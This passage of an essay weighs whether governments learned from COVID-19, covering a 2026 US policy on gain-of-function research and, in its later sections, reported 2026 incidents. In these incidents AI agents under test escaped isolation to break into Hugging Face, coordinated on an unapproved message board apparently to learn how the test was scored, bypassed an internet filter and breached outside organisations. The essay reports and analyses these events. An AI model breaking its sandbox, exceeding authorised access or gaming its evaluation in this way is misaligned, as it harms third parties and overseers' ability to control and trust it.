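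The result was the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, including making a pathogen spread more easily, weakening the protection vaccines give and recreating an extinct pathogen. A new review body will judge borderline projects. Scientists classify their own proposals, but the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of those declared harmless each year. A laboratory can lose its federal funding for up to five years over a false declaration. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

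Agencies had until mid-October to set up the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance. Projects already flagged as risky stay paused until both are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). There was no sign of the guidance by early December, so the 2025 suspension remained the main restriction. That suspension will end once the new system starts, and reviewers may allow some paused projects to resume.

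The policy covers only research with a federal connection. According to its first footnote, stopping all research of this type in the United States would require a new statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that the country has no general law on laboratory safety and that federal rules do not cover most privately funded research. The policy encourages other countries to stop this research but cannot compel them.

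### Does the policy count against Soares?

The new US policy counts against the claim that nothing could be done, because the world's largest public funder of medical research has stopped paying for the kind of work that Soares complained about. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against these experiments, welcomes the prohibition and calls its rules on responsibility radical.

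But Soares had asked for a worldwide ban. A funding rule in one country, more than six years after the pandemic began, is a much smaller achievement, and a later president could reverse it as easily as officials lifted the earlier pause in 2017.

The policy also gives little reason to hope that wiser advisers will gradually gain influence. The administration that issued it blamed the pandemic on a laboratory leak and cancelled mRNA vaccine projects, which would have helped in the next pandemic. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls on this research, said the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. The article also reports that about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

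Soares may have underestimated the opposition to a ban. He thought only a handful of researchers supported gain-of-function experiments. But the American Society for Microbiology warned that the federal policy against them would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. A ban broad enough to cover every dangerous experiment will also affect scientists who do safer work, and they have good reason to object.

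The disputed origin of the pandemic also weakens his test. Some people think the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. If it came from animals, the pandemic was not a direct warning about gain-of-function research, so governments that left the research alone were not ignoring one.

Even so, the pandemic showed how much a laboratory accident could cost. Suppose that gain-of-function research adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that costs the United States $7 trillion. The expected loss is

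$7 trillion × 0.0001 = $700 million a year

so the research would need to bring benefits worth at least that much. Scientists disagree about whether the real chance is anywhere near 1 in 10,000. Knowing where this virus came from would help, but the case for restricting the research does not depend on it.

### September 11, Y2K and other counterexamples

Several readers thought Soares was drawing too much from one case. One listed dangers that had prompted strong action, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Y2K, a fault in how computers stored dates that threatened to disrupt them on 1 January 2000. The reader also listed asteroids, which astronomers now track, and Soviet nuclear weapons, which an American programme was set up to secure and dismantle. The reader thought governments act when a danger threatens decision-makers personally, its timing is clear and remedies are ready.

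A disaster can produce a law quickly, but the law may not be a good one. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, within 45 days of the September 11 attacks. Sandberg warned in 2020 that the pandemic could lead to "hygiene theatre", meaning visible precautions that calm people without protecting them, much as some airport security did after 2001. Unlike AI, the Y2K computer bug had a fixed deadline and a known repair. Sandberg noted that many people now remember Y2K as a hoax because the repairs worked, and a government that prevents an AI disaster may also be accused of raising a false alarm.

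Another commenter argued that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at an easier one, so there was still perhaps a 10% chance of a sane response to AI. The American record in 2020 supports the claim about uneven competence, since the government handled testing badly and vaccine development well.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied that Soares did not think governments always fail. Soares thought AI was a harder problem than any government had ever solved, so handling it as well as they handled Y2K would not be enough. Bensinger argued that anyone who wanted to rely on governments needed clear signs that outside advice could make at least one of them perform better than any government in history. He thought COVID-19 was probably the best chance to test this before the AI problem arrived, and that the results were poor. He still thought it worth trying to improve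 governments, but he preferred plans that could succeed without them.

That is a reasonable rule for making plans, and one can accept it without believing that governments are hopeless. But it depends heavily on the premise that handling AI would require governments to perform better than they ever have, and the pandemic offers no evidence about that. If compulsory testing and control of a few chip manufacturers turned out to be enough, a moderately competent government could manage both after a bad scare.

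*Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19* argues that pandemics are the easy case because natural warnings come repeatedly and most are mild, whereas AI "might give us just one". On this view, an AI warning shot would have more effect than COVID-19 only if it were more drastic or easier to act on.

The number of warnings matters a great deal. If each has a chance *q* of prompting effective action, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of *n* warnings succeeds is

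1 − (1 − q)^n

If each warning has a 10% chance of prompting action (*q* = 10%), five warnings have a 41% chance between them. Later warnings add much less if the same companies and politicians block action every time. The prediction that there might be only one AI warning already looks too pessimistic, because there were several in 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could hack into computer systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI told the public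 the next day.

In August 2026 METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. This is close to alignment researchers' prediction that a system would pursue a goal by means its developers never intended.

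Other incidents followed. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations since April during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around an internet filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

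### What the companies chose to do

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Six days after that run started, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest risk category for hacking. The public version refused advanced hacking requests.

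OpenAI stopped more of its work after the September incident. It also shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

One of Soares's readers had suggested in 2022 that a warning shot might make the leading companies slow down without any change in policy, and hoped this could give safety researchers a couple of extra years. OpenAI's first pause lasted only two weeks, and the company can end the later ones whenever it decides its safeguards are good enough.

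Another reader cited a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That estimate now looks too low. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading companies were publicly discussing whether AI was advancing too fast, and that many of them said governments could play a crucial role in supervising it.

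### What governments required

| American response | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| White House accord with six technology companies, 29 September | Signed, but voluntary |
| Senate hearing on rogue AI, 30 September | Held without OpenAI's chief executive, who declined to appear |
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced 23 July | Not passed |
| American AI Security Act, introduced 10 November | Not passed |
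| New controls on exports of advanced chips, effective 19 November | Binding, but aimed at foreign access to computing power |

Under the accord, the companies agreed to measures such as internal and external safety audits. The Associated Press reported that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and resisted anything that might hold the industry back. By early December, Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most advanced models. California and the European Union required developers to report some serious incidents, but those rules came before the July attack.

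Two representatives introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the July attack, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents inside "structured testing", which is where the attack began. It also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have applied to the attack that prompted it.

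Other proposals went further. The American AI Security Act would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A June 2026 executive order, issued a month before the attack, had made such access voluntary. The same two sponsors had announced a bill on security standards for AI agents in September (Sabin 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

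It is hard to tell how much of this activity the attack caused. Senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill in September, but LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that they were motivated mainly by the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The attack did prompt a lawsuit, in which a legal advocacy group asked a California court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

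The chip controls show that the American government can impose binding rules on the AI industry. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the controls require licences for exports to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. They are meant to deny computing power to foreign rivals, which officials have tried to do for years, and do nothing to make American models safer.

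The lack of a safety law is only weak evidence for Soares's forecast, because fewer than five months had passed since the attack and nobody had died. After the crash of September 2008, Congress took nearly two years to pass its main financial reform. One of Soares's critics noted that campaigners usually expect a major reform to take six to ten years, though that pace may be too slow for AI.

Public pressure was growing by then. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in an exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the poll asked about AI and data centres together, and many voters may have been thinking about their bills, since data centres use a great deal of electricity and water. Voters also approved more than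 40 local and state measures to restrict them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect investigations in the new Congress but say it is unclear what form any AI policy will take. President Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes.

### Where the comparison with a pandemic fails

An AI incident differs from a pandemic in ways that make action easier in some respects and harder in others:

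- A company can switch off its own model, whereas nobody can switch off a virus. But one company's pause does not stop its competitors.
- OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents in about a week. Scientists still disagree about where the coronavirus came from.
- Gain-of-function research makes little money for anyone, while President Trump regards AI as vital to the stock market and to competition with other countries.
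- Everyone understands death from disease. The July attack physically harmed nobody, and to most people it probably looked like an ordinary hack.
- Countries have agreed rules for reporting outbreaks. AI accidents do not fall into such clear categories, as Mengesha points out, and other industries built their systems for handling emergencies over decades, often after disasters.

Mengesha proposes that AI companies, cloud providers and governments file plans stating what they would do in particular emergencies and what would trigger those actions. A public registry would look for gaps between the plans. This would address the kind of confusion between agencies that slowed American testing in 2020, but it would not give anyone the power to stop a careless company.

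The most dangerous systems might also give no warning, since an AI system with the wrong aims could behave well until people could no longer stop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read. If developers correct only the behaviour they can see after such incidents, later systems may cause fewer visible accidents without being any safer, and politicians could mistake the drop in accidents for progress.
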